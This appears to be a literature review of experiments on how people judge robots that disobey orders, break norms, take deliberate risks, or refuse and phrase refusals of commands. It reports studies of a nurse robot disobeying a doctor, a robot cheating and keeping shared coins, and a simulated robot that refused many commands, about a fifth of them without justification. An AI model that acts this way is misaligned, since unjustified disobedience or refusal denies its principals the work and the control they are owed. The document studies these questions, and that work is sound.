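In the mine scenario, no one tells the robot what to do. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, uses a scenario in which a doctor gives an order. It is set in 2035, and a patient refuses to take a medicine. The supervising doctor has told the nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. The nurse has information suggesting that the medicine is not absolutely necessary, and either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone.

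The nurse is normally expected to follow the doctor's instruction. Respect for the patient's autonomy could override this norm, while concern for the patient's welfare gives the nurse some reason to obey. Participants rated the nurse's decision on ten items, such as whether it was "morally right" or "inhumane". The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more approval.

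They ran four main experiments. Each of the last three added one change to the story to test whether something other than the nurse being a robot could explain the first result. The last column shows how much lower the robot scored than the human when it used force.

| Participants | Added to the story | Robot's disadvantage after using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135, in a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
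| 981, online | The nurse is competent, or makes constant mistakes | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267, in a library in Helsinki | The patient's condition is unchanged the next day, or the patient has died of a sudden illness | 0.56 if unchanged, 0.70 if dead |
| 500, online | The doctor is a human, or an AI | Probably about 0.7 on average |

The article reports a coefficient of 1.44 for the last experiment. This seems to be the sum of the differences for the human doctor and the AI doctor, since an average difference of 1.44 points would have given a much larger test statistic in a sample of this size.

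In all four experiments, people judged the robot more harshly than the human for using force. They did not judge it more harshly for disobeying the doctor to respect the patient's wishes, though this may not hold beyond this story. People judged a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI doctor more favourably than they judged the other disobedient nurses.

People preferred a human nurse to disobey the doctor if the nurse was competent, but to obey if the nurse was incompetent. This makes sense if someone who keeps making mistakes should defer to the doctor. Competence did not reverse people's preference for the robot nurse, and Laakasuo and colleagues could not explain why.

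Before the experiments, an anthropologist read a version of the story in which the robot used force to 30 people aged 69 to 97 living in care homes in southern Finland. The residents were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that many forgot the nurse was a robot. They disagreed about whether a human nurse would have been better. Some thought force from a human would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Others said a human could at least explain the decision or ask the doctor what the order meant. Two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did.

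The residents' comments suggest that people may object to a robot using force partly because they do not expect to be able to question it. The experiments do not test this, because the nurse never gives a reason. A robot that explained why the patient needed the medicine might have lost less approval.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of principles such as autonomy. But disobedience is fairly easy to accept in their story. The medicine would help, but the patient could recover without it, so respecting the patient's wishes does little harm. If the patient had needed insulin, people might have wanted the robot to obey. The robot would also have to use force to obey the doctor, but could disobey by doing nothing to the patient. The experiments therefore don't test whether people would accept a robot that disobeyed by doing something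 drastic.

People may also approve of a nurse's decision without trusting the nurse more. *Ethics 4.0* (2023) compared human and robot nurses who either respected a patient's autonomy or decided for the patient's own good. Participants saw the nurses who respected autonomy as warmer but less competent and less trustworthy. They trusted nurses more when they put the patient's health first and described the benefits of the treatment. Maria's daughter might likewise admire a robot that lets Maria refuse her tablets, but choose a robot carer that insists she take them.

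Laakasuo and colleagues summarize a 2019 study in which Malle and colleagues compared how people judge human and artificial agents under military orders to kill. Participants blamed a human more for cancelling a strike than for launching it, because cancelling it broke the chain of command. They blamed an AI less severely for disobeying, perhaps because they saw it as less bound by that chain. The difference shrank when both agents were free to decide for themselves. This suggests that people can give an order different weight depending on who receives it. A soldier has a duty to obey as a member of an organization, and people may not think of a machine as a member in the same sense.

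### Wording, stated principles and physical presence

Some apparent differences between judgments of humans and robots depend on how the experimenter describes the agents. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* compared a robot with a human in its experiments on mental-state wording. When the stories described mental states, people saw the human's bad consequences as more intentional than the good ones, but made no such distinction for the robot. After the researchers changed the stories and the question about responsibility, the ratings of both agents followed the same pattern.

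A principle that the robot announces in advance seems to matter less. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban took five principles from how 348 people had explained a human's or robot's behaviour. In the next study, the robot told 410 people which principle it followed and then described how it had acted in several situations. None of the principles was a technical account of sensors or software. The closest was a rule to do what is logical, so we can't tell from this study whether people judge a robot differently when it describes itself as a machine.

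Several of the situations were everyday norm conflicts. Participants rated the robot's behaviour from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), and the averages stayed near the middle of the scale:

- The robot cheated at trivia to get even with an opponent who was cheating: 3.80.
- It harmed someone to protect its friends: 3.97.
- It disobeyed one boss to respect another: 4.45.
- It broke a promise to one "sibling" to keep a promise to another: 4.52.

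Only the case of harm showed any sign that the stated principle mattered. People rated the robot at 3.30 if it had said it always acts for others, and at about 4.30 if it had said it acts for itself or does what is logical. Perhaps harming someone looks worse from a robot that claims to care about others. However, follow-up tests found no reliable difference between any two principles. About a third of participants also failed to identify the principle the robot had stated, so many of them may have judged its behaviour with a different one in mind.

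Banks and Koban repeated the study with the robot in the room because earlier research had suggested that people judge robots differently in person. COVID-19 restrictions ended the work after 76 students had taken part, about 15 for each principle. With so few people, the study could miss small or medium effects. Neither study included a human who behaved the same way as the robot, so the two studies cannot show whether a robot's physical presence makes people judge it more or less like a human.

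### What lethal dilemmas show about everyday rules

Household robots will rarely have to choose who dies, but Komatsu and colleagues argue that such dilemmas are still useful because they capture the norm conflicts that arise in complex situations and make people adjust their judgments to the conflict. They want to learn which norms designers should build into robots that make serious decisions, not whether people are utilitarians.

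A dilemma isolates the conflict between norms by removing other grounds for criticism. Wächter and Lindner's childminding robot could have phoned the parent about the film, but the agent in the mine dilemma has nobody to phone and knows what each option will lead to. If people blame a robot more than a human in that dilemma, the reason cannot be that they think the robot overlooked a better option. Researchers cannot ethically stage an event like the one in the mine, although they can stage minor violations such as cheating.

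But most everyday rule-breaking lacks the features that isolate the conflict in the dilemma. A care robot often has to guess what will happen, and it may be able to ask its principal, wait or choose a less drastic option. People will judge how well it predicted the outcome and used these options, as well as which norm it put first. The dilemma also shows little about how important a norm must be before it can override an instruction, because saving four lives is a strong reason to break almost any rule, and most everyday violations have much weaker reasons.

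The direction of the difference can also change with the situation. In the mine, people blamed robots more than humans for not intervening, but on the hospital ward they judged robots more harshly for intervening. The ratings measure different things, and the situations differ in how much harm the robot's inaction would cause. A designer who relied only on the results from the mine might therefore build a robot that intervenes more than patients want.

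## Trust after a robot's deliberate choice in a shared task

In a shared task, the participant works with the robot and bears the consequences of its decision, usually lost points or simulated danger. People who read a vignette about the mine or the hospital ward lose nothing. The participant has also already seen the robot work, and so has some trust in it that the decision can reduce. The participant experiences the harm before learning the robot's reason, while a vignette can present both at once, and must keep working with the robot afterwards.

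Trust has a more definite meaning in a shared task than in a vignette study. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, Esther Kox and colleagues (2025) define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable by acting on an agent's decisions. Readers of a vignette can say whether they would trust the robot, but they are not vulnerable to it because they don't act on its decisions.

### A missed explosive or a calculated risk

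Kox and colleagues sent 44 students, nearly all of them Dutch, on two simulated military missions that looked like a first-person shooter game. Each student played a scout who had to search an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. Explosives were hidden in the area, so a partner with a sensor walked ahead and gave directions through a headset. Half of the students had a four-legged robot as their partner, and the other half had a human soldier. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled the robot. The soldier was controlled the same way, but the students in that group had met the person at the controls.

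Each mission followed the same course:

1. The partner gave a direction and reported that they had avoided an explosive. The student rated the partner.
2. The partner gave another direction, and an explosion went off a few metres ahead. It was startling but harmless. The student rated the partner again.
3. The partner explained what had happened and gave one more direction. The student rated the partner a last time before finding out whether that direction was safe.

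In one mission, the partner said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because "we had to keep moving" and they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. Every student heard both explanations, and about half heard the one about losing time first.

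The questionnaire measured three kinds of perceived trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 5. Ability is competence at the task, benevolence is concern for the student's interests, and integrity is sticking to principles the student finds acceptable. The averages below combine the human and robot partners.

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
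| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

All three ratings rose significantly after the partner reported an error, and benevolence and integrity almost returned to their starting levels. After the partner reported a choice, only ability rose. Integrity barely changed (p = .539), and benevolence fell by a further half point (p = .002), about half a standard deviation.

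Kox and colleagues report effect sizes as eta squared, which here is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. By convention, values above 0.14 are large. The effect size was 0.67 for the change in trust over the mission and 0.17 for the most important interaction, in which the three kinds of trustworthiness changed differently over time depending on the explanation. The students also liked the partner that made a choice much less (0.35). They were somewhat less willing to take it on another mission, but that difference was not significant.

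"Repaired" overstates the effect of the choice explanation on perceived ability, which regained only about a quarter of what it had lost, slightly less than it regained after the error. Every partner gave an explanation, so the study has no measure of how much perceived ability would have recovered without one. Some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion.

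The students' reaction to the error is more surprising, because Kox and colleagues had expected a partner with a weak sensor to keep looking incompetent. They suggest that "I failed" worked as an apology, and that some students didn't count the sensor as part of the partner. One student wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." On the path model of blame, an error caused by a weak sensor is unintentional, and the partner could have done little to prevent it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a similar result from Bai and Chen's navigation task, in which explanations repaired trust best when they attributed a failure to external factors and worst when they attributed it to a lack of integrity.

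The two explanations also differ in admission of fault, since only the partner that made an error admits one. In a fairer comparison, the partner that made a choice would say that it chose the quick route and was wrong not to warn the student. Hearing both explanations may also have widened the difference in how students judged them, since a student who had just forgiven an error caused by a faulty sensor might be harder on a partner that took the risk knowingly.

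Students responded the same way to the human and the robot. But with only 22 people in each group, a simple comparison would probably detect a difference only if it were about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The difference between judgments of robots and humans in the mine was much smaller.

### Whether the mission contradicts the vignettes

In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, justifications restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness even among people who disagreed with what it had done. In the mission, a partner seemed less benevolent after giving a reason for a deliberate choice than it had before. The experiments made different comparisons, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

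Phillips and Malle compared justifications for a norm violation with mere explanations of it, while Kox and colleagues compared a deliberate act with an accident. A good reason could help a robot that takes a risk on purpose and still leave it less trusted than a robot that took the risk by accident. To test whether the reason helped in the mission, an experimenter would need a robot partner that admits choosing the dangerous route but doesn't say why.

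The robot's explanation in the mission told the students both that it had taken the risk deliberately and why. Before it spoke, they had no particular reason to think it had accepted the danger on purpose, and many probably assumed it had missed the explosive. Learning that the risk was deliberate may have lowered their view of the robot's benevolence, while the reason may have kept that view from falling further. In a vignette that makes the robot's intention clear from the start, a justification adds only the reason.

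If there is a real difference beyond this, it could come from who was harmed. The students themselves walked towards the explosive, and Kox and colleagues think that perceived benevolence fell because the partner had put the mission before the student's safety. Someone who reads that a robot endangered a scout might admire its commitment to the mission, whereas the scout has learned that the robot will risk the scout's safety for it. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because the student was the person at risk in every mission.

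The partner's reason may also have been a poor one. It appealed to a goal that the students shared on paper, since they had been told to be quick as well as thorough. But the partner never said what the time was needed for, and a student at a keyboard has little reason to care whether an imaginary patrol finishes early. Kox and colleagues expect that soldiers, who may have learned to put a mission before their own safety, would have understood the choice better. "We were losing time" is also barely a justification in Phillips and Malle's sense, because it is only a constraint, and the listener has to work out which norm or value made speed so important. If the partner had said that a wounded scout would die unless they arrived within minutes, it would have named a norm that most students accept. On this reading the two studies are consistent, because the partner gave a mere explanation.

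Measurement explains less than one might expect. If Kox and colleagues had averaged their three scales, the partner that made a choice would have scored 2.9 both before and after its explanation, so a single trust score would not have turned their result into a recovery. It would only have hidden that ability rose while benevolence fell. The wording of the questions matters more. One of the benevolence items was "I believe that my partner would act in my best interest", and a partner that has just said it put the mission first has more or less answered it. A question about whether the robot makes sound decisions could easily have produced a better rating. The competence that Phillips and Malle think people appreciate in a robot is also closest to ability, the one rating that rose in the mission.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

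Of these possibilities, the weak reason and the late news of the partner's intention seem the most likely. An experimenter could test both by changing the script so that the partner gives a more important purpose, or announces before setting out that it will sometimes trade safety for speed. Kox and colleagues suspect that integrity failed to recover partly because the partner did not disclose its priorities until halfway through the mission. They found in an earlier study that trust fell less after wrong advice if the agent had said beforehand how certain it was. Advance notice would also give the scout a chance to object, although the students in this mission could hear their partner but not answer.

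### Apology, denial and compensation

In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, Timea Nagy and colleagues compared a robot's responses to its own moral and performance violations. Of apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence, they found compensation the most effective. The figures below come from Nagy's master's thesis on the same comparison, *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (2023), which describes the task in detail.

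Participants played seven rounds of an online game with Pepper, a humanoid robot shown only as a picture. Each player searched a maze for gold coins and then decided, without knowing the other's choice, whether to share the coins or keep them. If both shared, the game multiplied their coins and added the result to a team score, which could earn a bonus of $1.40. Keeping coins could earn $0.40 at most. Pepper proposed working as a team and shared its coins for three rounds.

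In the last four rounds, Pepper let the participant down. In the performance violation, it shared but had found no coins, while in the moral violation, it found coins and kept them. Both left the team with nothing for the round, and these equal losses help make the comparison fair. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) likewise examines how trust changes when the two kinds of failure have the same magnitude.

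After each violation, Pepper sent a message or stayed silent. Afterwards, 217 participants with valid answers rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

| Pepper's response | Moral trust: kept coins | Moral trust: found none | Willing to collaborate again: kept coins | Willing to collaborate again: found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 1.90 | 3.76 | 1.77 | 3.43 |
| Compensation | 2.46 | 4.68 | 2.84 | 5.05 |
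| Denial | 2.45 | 3.75 | 3.07 | 3.71 |
| Explanation | 2.80 | 3.83 | 2.64 | 2.92 |
| Silence | 3.09 | 3.86 | 2.62 | 4.00 |

Across both violations, compensation made people significantly more willing to collaborate again than an apology did. It also led to more trust in Pepper's performance than an apology or an explanation. Its advantage was clearest when Pepper had found no coins. When Pepper had kept the coins, moral trust was highest after silence and lowest after an apology. These differences may be due to chance, since some groups had only 14 people and Nagy found no significant evidence that the best response depended on the violation. Moral trust depended much more on what Pepper had done (partial eta squared = 0.24) than on how it responded afterward (0.04).

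Pepper followed a fixed script, whatever message it sent. It apologised and then did the same thing again, three times in all, which may be why participants rated it as less honest after apologies than after silence. The compensation was also only a promise of extra coins or points in later rounds. Even without these problems, trust is hard to repair after repeated failures. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes. After three mistakes, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored its trustworthiness.

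Pepper explained keeping its coins by saying that it wanted them for itself, that players commonly keep a large haul, or that it had hoped the participant would understand and the team bonus would be safe. It did not cite a norm that could outweigh the promise to cooperate, so none of these explanations justified its choice. The comparison therefore shows how people respond when a robot explains selfish behaviour, but not how they would respond if it had a good reason. An experimenter could test this by having Pepper give its coins to a third player who would otherwise go unpaid. The participant would lose just as much, but Pepper could justify the decision.

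Other studies disagree on the best response to moral violations. Kox and colleagues cite some in which denial worked better after a breach of integrity and apology worked better after a failure of ability, and another that found the opposite. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study, Pepper either played badly or cheated. In both cases, denial made participants more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did. People who were generally inclined to trust responded better to apologies. Denial also doesn't help a robot justify what it did.

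### What participants did with their own coins

The coin game also measured whether participants continued to share. In the groups where Pepper stayed silent, about 4% of participants kept their coins in round four, before they had seen Pepper let them down. After Pepper kept its coins, that proportion rose to 39%, 46% and 61% in the next three rounds. After Pepper found no coins, the proportions were 17%, 4% and 22%.

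A participant who shared with an unlucky Pepper also got nothing for the round, because multiplying by zero gives zero. Money alone therefore does not explain the difference. Most participants still shared with the unlucky Pepper, perhaps because they expected it to find coins next time or didn't hold bad luck against it. They were much less forgiving of a Pepper that had kept its coins.

Nagy found no effect of Pepper's messages on sharing, but the test was weak. It compared the percentage of sharers in each round, including the four rounds in which nobody had yet seen a message about a violation. Including those rounds could easily have hidden real differences in the last three.

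### Cheating for no good reason

People's reactions to a robot that breaks a norm without a good reason provide a baseline for judging how much a good reason helps. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) had 80 people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot. Depending on the group, the robot cheated, cursed or insulted the player, while in a comparison group it harmlessly stretched its hand. Participants reacted strongly to all three violations, but only those the robot cheated talked to it more and were more likely to describe it as an agent afterwards.

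This matters for justifications because, according to the path model, people consider reasons only for acts they see as intentional. Someone cheated by a robot may be more inclined to ask why than someone who has heard it swear. The experiment did not test this, since the robot gave no reason for its behavior.

Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception*, used a competitive scavenger hunt in which a robot cheated, made loud noises and committed other violations with one group but followed social norms with the other. The groups differed significantly in trust, enjoyment and discomfort, and the violations worsened people's attitudes to the robot. Some violations broke injunctive norms, which concern what people ought to do, and others broke descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do. Participants in the violation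 group experienced both kinds, so the comparison between groups cannot show how much of the lost trust was due to cheating and how much to noise.

These games confirm that people hold robots to ordinary social norms even when little is at stake, but they are only a rough baseline for justified violations. Cheating at rock-paper-scissors and leading someone towards an explosive differ in far more than whether the robot had a reason, so the difference between the two results would not show the effect of having one. A proper comparison would use the same violation in the same task, with a superseding norm in one group and none in the other. For example, a robot could cheat to finish a game early, either to win or because a fire alarm has gone off out of the player's earshot.

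### What simulated and laboratory tasks leave out

The robots' choices in these tasks had limited real consequences. Nobody in the simulated mission could be injured, and everyone in the coin game eventually received the team bonus, regardless of what Pepper had done. Students who know they are safe may forgive a risk that would appall them on an actual patrol, or they may object to it more because they don't feel the urgency meant to justify it.

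The tasks are also short. A mission took about 12 minutes, so the explosion was a large part of what a student knew about the partner. Maria's daughter, by contrast, might have seen her mother's robot behave well for two years before it lied. She could be more forgiving because of those two years, or she could start to doubt that the robot had behaved well during them.

Guo (2026) says in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* that most experiments on trust in robots have used simulations or videos. Guo instead put a robot in the room, where it guided participants through building a block structure and made a mistake. After it apologised, explained and promised to do better, trust in it returned to its initial level. Trust in a human who made the same mistake fell further and did not fully return, whereas human and robot partners fared alike in the mission. The robot's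 mistake was one of competence, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot in the room could win back trust after a deliberate choice. Guo also found that during the recovery, the gap between human and robot widened again in people's willingness to rely on their teammate but narrowed in perceived benevolence.

Ratings of a robot partner may therefore be a poor predictor of whether people will follow it. The students in the mission had to stay close to their partner and could not refuse its directions. A scout who thinks the robot is capable but indifferent to his safety might follow it across open ground but leave it at the first sign of explosives, or might ask for another partner.

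The participants in these studies were also teammates, opponents or followers of the robot, not its principals. The scout took directions from the partner, and Pepper broke a proposal it had made itself. When a robot sets aside its principal's instruction, the principal loses some control over it, in addition to any harm the decision causes. None of these tasks measured how people respond to that loss of control.

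## How people judge a robot that declines an instruction

A robot that openly declines an instruction breaks the norm of doing as it is told, but no other norm. The person it serves can still argue or do the job themselves, so refusal is usually the mildest violation a robot can commit against them. Unlike the coin game and the simulated mission, studies of refusal also include a person who gives the robot an order and doesn't get what they asked for.

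### Five conditions for accepting a command

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) explains why a robot needs all five. The examples below apply these conditions to Maria's robot.

| Condition | Question for the robot | Command it could decline |
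|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do this? | "Change her dressing", if nobody has taught it how |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | "Lift her out of the bath", if its arms are too weak |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | "Vacuum the hall", while it is helping her downstairs |
| Role and obligation | Does my role oblige me to do it? | "Come and mow my lawn", from a neighbour |
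| Permissibility | Would it violate a norm? | "Remind her every morning that Steven is dead" |

Not all of these refusals are norm violations. A robot that is too weak to lift Maria has not chosen to disobey, and the robot does not owe the neighbour help. Bad timing can create a norm conflict if both jobs are duties. Refusals based on permissibility are the most likely to be justified norm violations.

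Role and permissibility can be hard to separate. In one of Briggs and Williams's examples, a contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and it rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Briggs and colleagues discuss this case under role and obligation, but they fault the robot for not understanding property or what the order allows it to take. Taking the board would therefore also fail the test of permissibility.

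A robot's refusal can also help the people it works for. If someone mistakenly tells a robot to drive off a cliff, its objection alerts them to the mistake. If the instruction was deliberate, the objection may still protect the robot's owner.

### Whether people listen when a robot objects

Briggs and Scheutz tested this with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Participants had to tell it to knock over towers of coloured soda cans. When they first saw the robot, it was finishing the red tower. It knocked over the other towers on command but protested when they chose the red one. If they insisted, it kept protesting and eventually acted distressed. After three repeated requests, it obeyed.

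When the robot protested, nearly everyone who had not saved the red tower for last sent it to a different tower. Participants who came back to the red tower usually repeated the order to knock it down, but roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot complied. Briggs and colleagues report that the effect also appeared when a different robot had built the tower, when the robot was not humanoid, and when it communicated by text.

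These participants changed what they did, which is stronger evidence than a rating, but it isn't clear what persuaded them. Knocking over a tower of cans harms nobody, so they may have felt sorry for the robot or found the argument awkward. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which did no moral reasoning of its own. The protest gave people a chance to reconsider, but at least half went ahead with the instruction anyway.

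### Commands that are both wrong and impossible

Sometimes a robot has good reason to refuse an instruction both because the act is wrong and because it is unable to do it. If it mentions only its inability, it may imply that it would do it if it could, and if it mentions only that the act is wrong, it may imply that it is able to do it. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked 97 Americans which reasons they wanted to hear.

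Participants watched videos of a Nao robot standing between two people, one of whom, Gabbie, was asleep. The other person told the robot to push a cup onto Gabbie, drop it on her or throw it at her. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. The researchers varied the contents to change how wrong the command was, and the action to change how difficult it was. Each participant saw three of the nine resulting commands.

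After each command, participants chose the reply they preferred from four options. In all four, the robot said it could not carry out the command. It gave no reason in the first, said the act would be wrong in the second, gave its chance of failing in the third, and gave both reasons in the fourth.

| Command | Only that it is wrong | Both reasons | Only that it may fail | No reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
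| Push (10% chance of failure) | 47 | 37 | 5 | 8 |
| Drop (50%) | 40 | 47 | 3 | 7 |
| Throw (100%) | 45 | 42 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 132 | 126 | 13 | 20 |

In 258 of the 291 choices (89%), participants wanted the robot to say that the act was wrong. They were almost evenly divided over whether it should also mention its chance of failing. Some thought mentioning it weakened the moral point. One wrote that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted to know what the robot could do, or hoped that the person would stop asking if they knew the robot would fail.

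Hanson and colleagues see partial support for the idea that people always want the moral reason but want the practical one only when the task is very hard. The data fit the claim about the moral reason well but not the claim about the practical one, because the number of people who wanted both reasons hardly depended on difficulty. The researchers had also told participants in advance how hard each action was for the robot, so the practical reason gave them no new information. A user who doesn't know the robot's limits might find it more useful.

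Briggs and Scheutz list capacity before permissibility, so a robot that stopped at the first failed condition would say only that it was likely to miss Gabbie. Participants chose that reply just 13 times. A robot can avoid this reply by checking every condition before it answers and then choosing which reasons to give.

However, participants may not want a moral reason for every refusal. They rated even the orders that involved an empty cup as fairly wrong, at 4.7 out of 7 on average. A robot that brought up morality when a command was only slightly rude might seem self-righteous.

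### Showing concern or offering an alternative

A robot can also soften a refusal by expressing concern or suggesting an alternative. *When Robots Say No*, published in December 2025, introduces the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulation for training and testing robots that must decide when to refuse. To help build it, the researchers ran a vignette study with 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine.

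All ten vignettes contained a clearly risky request in a setting such as a hospital, laboratory or warehouse. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Each participant read all ten vignettes, with one of three responses chosen at random for each:

- The robot complies and lifts the crate, despite the risk of dropping it.
- It refuses empathically, saying that it is worried because lifting the crate could hurt someone.
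- It refuses constructively, saying that it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly to move it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the robot an average of 2.84 for trust when it complied, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused constructively. They rated constructive refusals as the safest and empathic ones as the most empathetic.

The large gap in trust between complying and refusing suggests that a robot can lose trust by obeying an obviously dangerous request. The gap of 0.09 between the two refusals is too small to show that offering an alternative earns more trust than expressing concern. Nobody rated a plain "no", so the study can't show how much trust either style adds to a simple refusal. In the crate example, both refusals mention safety, and that reason may have mattered more than the expression of concern or the offer of a dolly.

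The paper's other trust scores come from the simulation, not from human ratings. Trust there is a number between 0 and 1 that a formula updates after every step. It rises when the outcome is safe or the robot explains a refusal, and falls when obeying causes harm. The researchers used the vignette ratings to set the size of these changes. One simulated robot scored 0.98 while refusing about 19 commands per episode, although roughly a fifth of its refusals were unjustified. A real owner would probably lose patience with it, but the formula has no specific penalty for refusing a harmless command. Because the formula automatically raises trust when the robot explains a refusal, the simulation can't provide independent evidence that explanations preserve trust.

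### Matching the firmness of a refusal to the wrong

A robot that refuses a command criticises the person who gave it, particularly if the robot gives a moral reason. Linguists call a remark a "face threat" if it damages the public image that a person wants others to respect. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that the face threat of a robot's refusal should be proportional to how wrong the command is. The robot seems rude if its refusal is too harsh, and may seem to condone the command if its refusal is too mild.

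In the experiment, 58 people watched videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper replies with either a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or a harsh rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

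Participants rated Pepper's harshness on a scale from "not enough" to "too much". They thought it was much too harsh when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint. There was weaker evidence that they found its question about the wallet not harsh enough. Pepper's harshness seemed about right only when it questioned the student about the hint or rebuked the student over the wallet.

Proportionality explained how much people liked the robot less well. Pepper became less likeable in all four combinations of request and reply, but the drop was clear only when it rebuked the student for asking for a hint, not when it was too gentle about the wallet. If people liked a robot best for a proportionate reply, the more likeable reply should have depended on the request. A statistical model that allowed for this fitted the ratings slightly worse than one that did not (Bayes factors of 6.94 and 10.31,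 each compared with a model in which neither the request nor the reply mattered). Briggs and colleagues suggest that when it is unclear how serious a request is, a robot should err on the side of gentleness, at least if the goal is for people to like it.

A gentle question must still make clear that the robot objects. *Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) reports experiments on robots that respond to an immoral command by asking for clarification. In one, a person tells a robot to steal a cash box when there are two, one green and one red. If the robot asks which one, it sounds willing to steal either. Participants considered the theft less permissible when the robot instead said that it could not steal the green box or the red one because stealing was forbidden. In the Battleship study, Pepper's reply did not affect whether people thought the request was permissible, perhaps because neither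 reply made Pepper sound willing to comply.

### Formal and informal ways to refuse

People often soften criticism by joking, hinting or being friendly. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, tested whether robots should do the same. Their 31 participants played Riley, who is building a circuit with a robot and a colleague called Sam. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to do one of four things: hand over the code Sam needs to get paid, take time off the team's clock, agree that Sam is incompetent, or play a harmless prank on Sam.

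Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, repeated the study online with 200 people, who watched videos of the same requests and refusals. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how effective and how appropriate each refusal was. They also compared the harshness of the refusal with the wrongness of the request, on a scale where 4 meant the two matched and lower numbers meant the refusal was too polite.

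| Style | What the robot says | Effective | Appropriate | Harshness compared with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.17 | 5.76 | 3.75 |
| Formal | It apologises and says that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.13 | 6.14 | 2.90 |
| Familiar | It calls Riley "friend" and jokes about the team getting into trouble | 4.63 | 5.24 | 3.39 |
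| Vague | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.35 |

Participants found the blunt and formal refusals more effective than the familiar and vague ones, and they found the formal refusal the most appropriate. The familiar and vague replies may have done badly partly because the robot never says no in them. One participant asked, "How is the team member supposed to know whether that's a yes or no?" The study used only one wording for each style, so a friendly but clear refusal might do better.

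Mott and colleagues conclude that their results do not support strict proportionality, because the style that seemed most proportionate did not change with the request. However, their scale measures whether a reply is too polite or too harsh for a given request. If people judge a refusal against the wrong it responds to, a more serious request should make every refusal seem more polite by about the same amount, and the ratings fit this pattern. Added together, the average effects would put the blunt refusal at about 4.3 for the prank, slightly too harsh, and about 3.2 for Sam's payment code, somewhat too polite. People can therefore think a polite refusal is too mild for a serious wrong and still consider it the most appropriate reply for a robot. Similarly, in the Battleship study, a mild reply about the wallet was not harsh enough but did little damage to Pepper's likeability.

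Neither experiment tested a robot refusing an order from its owner or boss. Participants in the Battleship study saw Pepper and the student as near equals, with the student slightly in charge, and in the other experiment Riley is the robot's teammate. Briggs and colleagues expect a strongly worded refusal to be less effective when the person giving the order has higher status than the robot. An owner might accept a formal refusal from a household robot but return the robot to the shop if it rebuked them.

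Onlookers complicate matters further. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, sketch a formula that a robot could use to choose a reply:

Value of a reply = Σ (|A − B| − |A − C|) − Σ (I × F)

Each sum covers everyone present, including the person who gave the command.

- A is how serious the wrong actually is, and B is how serious each person thinks it is.
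- C is how serious the reply makes it sound.
- I is how much the person who gave the command cares about each listener's opinion.
- F is the face threat of the reply.

Suppose telling Maria every morning about Steven's death is an 8 out of 10 for seriousness, but her son thinks it is a 3. A refusal that makes it sound like an 8 corrects his view by 5 points, while one that makes it sound like a 5 corrects it by only 2. But if his sister is listening and he cares a great deal about her opinion, his embarrassment may outweigh the benefit of the firmer refusal.

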